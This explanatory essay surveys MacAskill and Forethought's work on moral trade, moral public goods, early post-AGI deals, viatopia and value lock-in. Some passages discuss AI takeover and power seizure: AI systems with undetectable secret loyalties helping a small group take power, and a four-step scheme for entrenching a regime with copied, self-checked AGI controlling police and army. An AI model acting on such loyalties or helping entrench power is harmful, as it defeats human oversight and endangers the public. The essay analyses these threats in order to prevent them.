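The table gives Forethought's assessment of whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, depending on which moral view is right. The middle column assumes that people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

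| The right moral view | With threats | Without threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded; goods can cancel bads; bads don't count much more than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded; goods can cancel bads; bads count much more than goods | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded; counts goods and bads separately; the floor is about as far from zero as the ceiling | Unlikely; value is zero at best | Likely |
| Bounded above; counts goods and bads separately; the floor is much lower or absent | Unlikely; probably worse than extinction | Likely |
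| Linear; bads don't count much more than goods | Unlikely, unless the view is unusually compatible with others | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| Linear; bads count much more than goods | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The right-hand column seems too optimistic about views that count goods and bads separately. In the earlier example of such a view, more than one star system's worth of bads could spoil a civilisation that filled 10^22 star systems. Even if threats were prevented, people might do that much harm through carelessness or self-interest.

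MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice. They also want society to set aside a small share of resources for views that are easy to satisfy, since this could secure a near-best future on many of those views with very little loss to the others. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse accepted that someone whose values everyone else can satisfy with little sacrifice could reasonably expect a great future through trade.

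In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He raised this to about 10% after encountering some of the arguments in "Convergence and Compromise", then lowered it to 5–10% after analysing them in more depth. These estimates are judgements rather than calculations, but the change matters for priorities. If the chance of survival is 80%, the old estimate makes perfecting the future worth at least 396 times as much as ending all risk to survival, while the new one makes it worth 36 to 76 times as much.

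### Moral public goods

A later proposal could improve the outlook for linear views. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", a good that everyone values. They value simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as the same amount of consensium, and simulations of other people hardly at all. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. But if they all switch to consensium, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes them 1,000 times better off.

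Consensium is an example of a moral public good, which people want to exist for moral reasons whether or not they benefit from it personally. An end to factory farming could be another. A moral public good only has to matter a little to a lot of people, whereas a hybrid good has to be nearly ideal on several views. For a deal to fund a moral public good to be worthwhile, the number of people who share power has to exceed the ratio of how much they value their private goods to how much they value the shared one. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor think ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and use this to argue for distributing power widely.

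Funding a shared good by contract is difficult because each person would prefer everyone else to pay. If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, a single refusal blocks it. If only 90% of people must sign, each person is tempted to leave it to the others. People who expect such a contract might even alter their own preferences so that they no longer value the good and nobody asks them to contribute. The essay therefore favours governments that can tax people and spend the money on goods that voters choose.

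The result also depends on people spending more on shared goods when the effective price falls. Donors today often don't, and give a fairly fixed share of their money to charity even after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar. The most popular good might also be the wrong one, such as leaving vast regions of space as nature reserves. Or people might cooperate with a smaller group that shares more of their values. Forethought's example is a nationalist who values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as consensium, and so would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. The proposal lowers how much motivation a great future requires, but many people would still have to place some value on the right thing.

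MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor also discuss evidential cooperation in large worlds, which requires no contact between the parties. If the universe or a wider multiverse contains huge numbers of agents who make decisions in similar ways, one agent's choice to fund consensium is evidence that the others will do the same. Even a dictator who ruled the whole world would then have a reason to contribute, because choosing to free-ride would be evidence that the others will free-ride too.

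One of MacAskill's arguments against concentrated power is that a dictator would probably have the wrong values and nobody to trade with. One critic objected that this ignores acausal trade, which is trade between parties who cannot affect each other. The critic worried more about a decentralised, competitive world, where AI-optimised persuasion might replace human debate and derail philosophical progress. That could prevent acausal trades, which the critic thought would be worth far more than ordinary ones.

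MacAskill and his co-authors agree that this kind of cooperation doesn't depend on how power is distributed. But a dictator would have to accept the decision theory behind it and choose to act on it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill argued that people with total power are less likely to reflect well, because reflection tends to come from dealing with others as equals. His argument answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that debate between equals would withstand AI-optimised persuasion.

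### How and when people decide

If only a few people hold power, the right view may have no supporters among them. If one person in a million holds it, the chance that at least one of 100 randomly chosen rulers does is about 1 in 10,000. Even when power is widespread, the way decisions are made can rule out the best futures. Under majority rule, the majority can ban things that only a minority prizes. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to bans on MDMA and psychedelics, drugs that a minority of people value highly and that arguably do little social harm.

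The outcome also depends on whether a method satisfies people's preferences or pools their judgements about what is right. For instance, most owners of digital workers might want to keep them but admit that owning them is wrong. Satisfying preferences would let the owners keep the workers, while pooling moral judgements might free them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of pooling is the Kemeny–Young method, which chooses the ranking of options that conflicts least with everyone's individual rankings.

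The timing of a decision can also change the result. Nash bargaining, a standard model from economics, selects the agreement that maximises the product of each side's gains over having no deal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that some people want 100 units for themselves before they spend anything on other aims. While they are poor, a bargain can give them most of what they want with at most 100 units. Once they have that, each further unit is worth the same to them as the last, so satisfying them takes far more resources. People today are also unsure what they would value after reflection, which may make them more willing to commit to a fair process now than after they find out.

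### Deals before an intelligence explosion

Moorhouse developed this point in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), published in March. An intelligence explosion is a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI. Moorhouse argues that some valuable deals are possible only before or early in one, because they depend on neither side knowing how things will turn out. Insurance works in the same way, since nobody will insure a house that has already burned down. The essay describes three kinds of deal:

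- **Shares of future resources.** The US and China could agree to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate.
- **The total amount of resources.** Suppose Annie and Bob will each have either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. Bob is cautious and values this gamble at only 31.6 units. He agrees to pay Annie 30 if resources are plentiful, and she agrees to pay him 8 if they are scarce. This raises the value of Bob's position to 35.5 units and Annie's average from 55 to 66.
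- **Moral questions.** Ava might care much more about having resources if moral realism is true, so Ben agrees to pay her if it is, and she agrees to pay him if it isn't. An AI that both of them trust could settle the question later.

The deal between great powers has the highest stakes. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Moorhouse assumes that every tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable, so utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as having 100 units for certain. An equal split would give each side 5,000 units, 50 times as much.

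At even odds, this deal leaves 9,800 units of resources after giving each side just enough to make it agree. This surplus, which measures the deal's benefits, falls to 6,016 units if one side has a 90% chance of winning and to 879 if it has a 99% chance. Waiting therefore tends to reduce the surplus. For example, if one side's chance is now 80%, the surplus is about 8,400 units. If new information is equally likely to move that chance to 70% or 90%, the average surplus afterwards is only about 7,700.

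These results depend on the powers being cautious and agreeing on the odds. A power that valued resources linearly would value the original gamble at 5,000.5 units and gain nothing from an equal split. If each side were 95% confident of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, so no deal would be possible. The case for early power-sharing is therefore weakest for rivals who are overconfident or value resources linearly.

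Enforcement is another problem, because a power that is about to dominate has little reason to keep its promises. Moorhouse suggests that the two sides could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, much as the SALT and START arms treaties relied on each side being able to monitor the other. They could also hand enforcement to AI systems that would punish their own side for cheating, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the agreement. All of these plans could fail if one side secretly developed a decisive technology. Moorhouse is unsure whether a deal could hold but is "more hopeful than not".

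Courts could enforce private deals, but they may not enforce promises about future income. If governments auction off resources in space, people can commit wealth they already have. If governments instead give citizens shares of those resources, people would have to promise wealth they don't yet own, and common law generally doesn't let anyone sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

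The main objection to early deals is that people would be making enormous decisions before they were wise enough. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought's essay proposes several safeguards:

- People would have to show that they understood a deal before making it.
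- Nobody could stake more than, say, 10% of their future resources.
- A court or a trusted AI could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it.

The cap is the simplest of these to apply because it limits the damage without requiring anyone to judge who is wise. Moorhouse would introduce the most promising kinds of deal gradually, and most favors power-sharing between states.

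A commenter on the essay suggested that some agents might not need early deals. After enough reflection, they could compensate whoever had been unlucky, as if everyone had bought insurance beforehand. The winner would have to choose to do this after it had already won.

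## Viatopia as an aim, and how it has been received

People who doubt that anyone knows which future is best still need an aim, and MacAskill proposes viatopia, which he mentioned only briefly in August 2025. According to Brobin, the introductory essay ends by advising against a narrow picture of the best future and recommending a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards the best future. MacAskill added that such a society would plausibly have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many futures still open, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions.

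Forethought published an essay devoted to the idea, *Viatopia*, on 7 January 2026. The name means "by way of this place". MacAskill thinks humanity can recognise a good position to steer from without knowing its destination. In the same way, a teenager with no career in mind can see the use of a good education, and lost travellers can head for high ground before they know which way to go.

### Utopia, protopia and the long reflection

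Utopians choose an ideal end-state for society and aim at it. MacAskill objects that people since Plato have confidently described perfect societies that their descendants found obviously flawed. He expects any utopia designed today to look just as bad to people with a better understanding.

The futurist Kevin Kelly's "protopianism", which the philosopher Karl Popper had earlier called piecemeal engineering, goes to the other extreme. Protopians have no grand vision and fix the most urgent problem, then the next. MacAskill likes much about this approach, but he expects the transition to superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once. Protopianism gives no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

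MacAskill and Ord had proposed a "long reflection", a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity works out what the most flourishing society would be. This is one possible form of viatopia. Another might rely on trade between groups that never come to agree. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that viatopia isn't very interesting if great futures are easy to reach, because we would probably get to one anyway.

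### Societal primary goods

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things that would help a society whatever future its members aim for. His examples are material abundance, scientific and technological capability, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to gain from trade and to avoid war and other destructive competition.

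These goods would be just as useful to a society with terrible aims, since slave owners also want wealth, technology and peace. Putting a society on track for a great future therefore depends mostly on some further conditions that MacAskill lists, which help a society steer itself:

- A wide range of futures remains possible.
- People are able and motivated to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments win out over time.
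- Decision-making processes give people as much as possible of what they value.
- These arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

MacAskill calls the list provisional and has promised later essays on what viatopia would look like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists five articles from February to April 2026. None is titled as a sequel, though some cover related subjects such as moral public goods and the character of AI systems. In the interview he named four open questions: how widely to distribute power, which beings should have it, when to make the biggest decisions, and how to make them. He said these questions matter more than his current answers, which change a lot.

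### Whether present choices can last

Aiming for viatopia makes sense only if present choices can affect the distant future. A common objection to the series is that the effects of these choices will eventually wash out. Critics who make this objection treat extinction as an exception, because its effects could last, and conclude that longtermists should concentrate on survival.

MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably rebuild civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling our part of the cosmos. If both chances were 50%, there would be only a 25% chance that our part of the cosmos stayed empty. Someone who expected these replacements to be as good as humanity should then value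 preventing extinction about 75% less.

An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run must judge one civilisation to be worse than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgement while refusing to compare a US-dominated future with a China-dominated one. A sceptic could answer that human-run futures resemble each other far more than they resemble AI-run ones. But the sceptic would then need a good case against "No Easy Eutopia", which implies that human-run futures vary enormously in value.

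To answer the objection fully, MacAskill needs effects that could easily have gone otherwise, last about as long as civilisation, and predictably change its expected value. He calls this persistent path-dependence. He finds the more familiar term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state nobody can leave, while a ruler who could change course but never does would have much the same effect. He therefore adopts a looser definition from *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), under which a feature of society is locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

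Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make institutions capable of pursuing a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. MacAskill explains how a dominant power might do this:

1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and want to enforce it.
2. It gives the AGI control of the police and army, or makes every military and police robot obey the constitution.
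3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions haven't drifted from their goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could use the same method to make a treaty permanent.

Other technologies would remove some of the usual causes of change. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who could design their successors, or their subjects, wouldn't need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. People could edit their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable. New technology would no longer upset the political order once society had invented nearly everything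 it could. A single world power would face no outside rivals. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claimed them first might keep them forever.

A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. Leaders who were secure for 10 years could use that time to become secure for another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible.

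These mechanisms show that a determined ruler could make values last, but they give less reason to think anyone can predict which changes would be good for the distant future. The case is most convincing for preventing a global dictatorship. Dictators would be poorly placed to reflect or trade, and MacAskill adds that they are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected to MacAskill's earlier claims about lock-in. Hanson argued that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so lock-in wouldn't last forever. That hardly affects the practical argument, because a billion years is still a very long time. Hanson also noted that pausing the competition between values would take a strong central power. This is a more serious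 problem for viatopia, which has to be stable without concentrating power.

MacAskill guesses that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Differences in how this century could go would then account for about a third of the total variance. The standard deviation of the future's expected value across those possibilities would be about 58% of the standard deviation of its value overall. The guess does not cover how much deliberate effort could change the result.

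### What the aim recommends

Most of the practical proposals come from Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, which MacAskill wrote before the viatopia essay. He warns that many of them may be misguided or even harmful.

MacAskill draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems might be personally loyal to a leader or have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or a few people might have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. To prevent autocracy, governments and companies could require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, restrict even senior executives' access, and buy military AI from several suppliers.

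MacAskill also wants to stop any single country from dominating the world after AGI, because even a democracy could turn autocratic once it no longer needs its citizens' labour. He prefers a project run by several democracies to one run by the US alone. If each of five democracies had an independent one-in-five chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so would be about 1 in 3,000. The risks aren't independent, though, since AI could weaken workers' bargaining power in all five at once. In the interview, MacAskill acknowledged a "huge tension" between a joint project and his fear of concentrated power, and said he was unsure whether such a project would be better than leaving development to regulated private companies.

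Major new laws and institutions could be temporary, expiring perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems had done a set amount of computation, unless lawmakers renewed them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The founders of Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the US. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and these came into force four years after that.

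MacAskill suggests using sunset clauses for AI rights, the use of space, and the governance of any project to build AGI. But by his own account of lock-in, leaders could use a temporary mandate to make their power permanent, so an expiry date protects people only if they can still refuse renewal.

A country or company that seized unclaimed resources in the solar system could gain about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight, and could outgrow its rivals without attacking them. MacAskill proposes restrictions on space activity that might apply only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Because almost all other resources lie beyond the solar system, new treaties could also require international agreement before anyone travels to other stars. He thinks this requirement would meet little resistance today.

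In the interview he went further and suggested that no one settle outside the solar system before 2100. He calls this "lock-out", a firm commitment meant to keep a larger decision open. Enforcement would be difficult because, by MacAskill's estimate, sending small probes to every reachable galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output. A dominant country might enforce a ban, but it could also break it. On Forethought's podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the US around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the US could use that lead to keep rivals out of space.

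MacAskill's other proposals are:

- slowing the intelligence explosion
- careful governance of whichever project builds superintelligence
- AI with good moral character
- early public discussion of AI rights
- better voting systems
- preventing catastrophes that fall short of extinction but could destroy democracies
- AI tools that help people to reason and deliberate
- putting responsible people in charge of key decisions

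### Whether viatopia favours liberal values

Viatopia is meant to suit people with very different ideas of a good future, but its conditions suit some of them much better than others. Open debate, reflection and a wide choice of futures appeal to people who think they might be wrong. A religious believer who is certain of a revealed truth may see them as temptations to abandon that truth. In the interview, MacAskill said fundamentalists might want to protect themselves from opposing arguments. A society that met his conditions would have to limit their freedom to do so or accept that some people would never reflect.

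MacAskill's arguments for these conditions are largely about avoiding error, and they would persuade many people who aren't liberals. But someone who is certain enough of one moral view sees little error to avoid. Viatopia is therefore better described as a broadly liberal aim that leaves its final destination open than as one that is neutral between moral views.

MacAskill welcomed interviewer Rob Wiblin's comparison of viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, where delegates spent the summer of 1787 designing procedures that later generations could use and amend. The convention also shows how procedures can favour one side. The Constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in Congress, which gave slave states extra power, and it barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Animals and digital beings could likewise be disadvantaged if they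 have no say in designing a viatopia's procedures.

By definition, a viatopia must be on track for a near-best future. But Forethought's own analysis suggests that if a linear view is correct, even widespread trade without threats would probably not produce a mostly-great future. In that case, a society could meet every condition on the list and still not be a viatopia.

### When the conditions conflict

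Wiblin asked MacAskill whether viatopia was "slightly vacuous", since it amounts to saying that we should get into a good position to reach a good future. MacAskill replied that it is meant as a framework for organising our thinking, and that it leads to different recommendations from utopianism and protopianism. A utopian might build an AI that maximised happiness and put it in charge, while a protopian might rush towards superintelligence to end disease and death. Someone aiming for viatopia would reject either plan if it risked locking in a bad future.

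The contrast with protopianism is less clear than this suggests. Wiblin's summary of the interview in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026) says that protopianism risks missing existential threats. But during the interview, Wiblin pointed out that if AI might soon kill everyone, that is a near-term problem too. MacAskill answered that protopianism still gave no way to tell which problem mattered more.

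A commenter on the January essay asked for cases where the two approaches would differ, since protopians presumably also want wealth, knowledge and safety. The ban on interstellar settlement is one such case, because it solves no problem that anyone has today.

The list of conditions doesn't settle how fast to develop AI either. Faster progress would bring abundance sooner, while slower progress might reduce risk and leave more time to reflect. The list includes all three without weighting them. MacAskill favours caution because he thinks lasting mistakes are far worse than delays. That judgement comes from his view of the long-run stakes, and a protopian who shared that view could reach the same conclusion.

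The distribution of power creates a similar conflict. MacAskill notes that if the future's value is a product of independent factors, it can be better for one person to make all the major decisions, because success on one factor then tends to come with success on the others. In the series' five-factor example, a single decision-maker could score 28% lower on every factor and still do as well on average as many independent decision-makers.

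MacAskill nonetheless strongly favours distributing power, and thinks people who believe they should be in charge ought to distrust that belief. Decisions could also become more correlated without a ruler if the people making them shared good advice and debated each other.

Binding early deals are hard to reconcile with keeping options open. A deal between great powers to share future resources is valuable because the eventual winner can't back out. If it had to be renewed after 20 years, the winner could refuse, and the deal would protect nobody. Temporary commitments therefore suit questions where people expect to learn more, such as how to treat AI or use space. Agreements about who keeps a share of power would have to be permanent, or nearly so, to preserve any choice of futures.

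A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested aiming for viatopia "all the way down", meaning that society would never settle on a final answer to how it ought to live. This would guard against confident mistakes. But some moral views value irreversible things, such as permanent nature reserves or vast new populations, and those views would lose out if society always put off the decision.

### Markets, local experiments and deeper reflection

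One commenter on the essay argued that markets might be the best route to viatopia. Governments would need to tax activities that harm others and prevent any single superintelligence from dominating the market, and a good future could then emerge without anyone designing it. The commenter relied on the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which describe how markets work when nothing obstructs them.

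Another commenter replied that the first theorem guarantees only an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing, which could still leave one person owning nearly everything and billions living in misery. Under the second theorem, markets can reach the best outcome, but only after a possibly enormous redistribution of wealth. The first commenter agreed that redistribution was essential, and suggested that existing institutions might cope if they grew with the economy.

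Even with redistribution, markets respond only to what people with money want. Animals and digital beings without property would have no influence on them, and moral public goods would tend to be underfunded. Even a perfectly working market could lead to a bad future if its customers had bad values.

A different reader proposed combining all three approaches. Small societies would test their own ideas of utopia, a dedicated budwould pay for fixing urgent problems, and viatopia would be the shared culture. Organisations building superintelligence would sign up to principles such as avoiding irreversible lock-in, distributing power and sharing wealth widely. The reader thought the shared culture would be the hardest part, because common values usually emerge from history rather than design, but cited the UN Charter as a partial precedent. Local experiments would be less useful if the most important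 decisions, such as who owns the galaxies, had to be made globally.

A 2025 series of competition essays took viatopia as the foundation for "deep reflection", a comprehensive study of everything that might affect the value of the future. Its author argued that dozens of considerations, perhaps more than a hundred, multiply together, so fixing only a few would achieve little. The author also argued that viatopia would make the study politically possible, because people could support viatopia without caring much about the distant future.

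Carl Shulman's argument for concentrating on worlds where value is less fragile counts against this plan. The author replied that AI could do much of the research. That would help only if the AI were good at questions whose answers are hard to check and powerful people acted on what it found.

Another newsletter reader doubted that there would be enough public will to slow down, and asked how AI companies and the public could agree before making irreversible changes. MacAskill is hopeful partly because he thinks the leaders of both the US and China would want to slow a very rapid explosion, since an economy that doubled every six months would threaten their position. Each country would still be tempted to race ahead in secret. He expects spying to expose most attempts, which would give the two governments repeated chances to cooperate or retaliate. But he also thinks limits on software progress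 would be hard to enforce.
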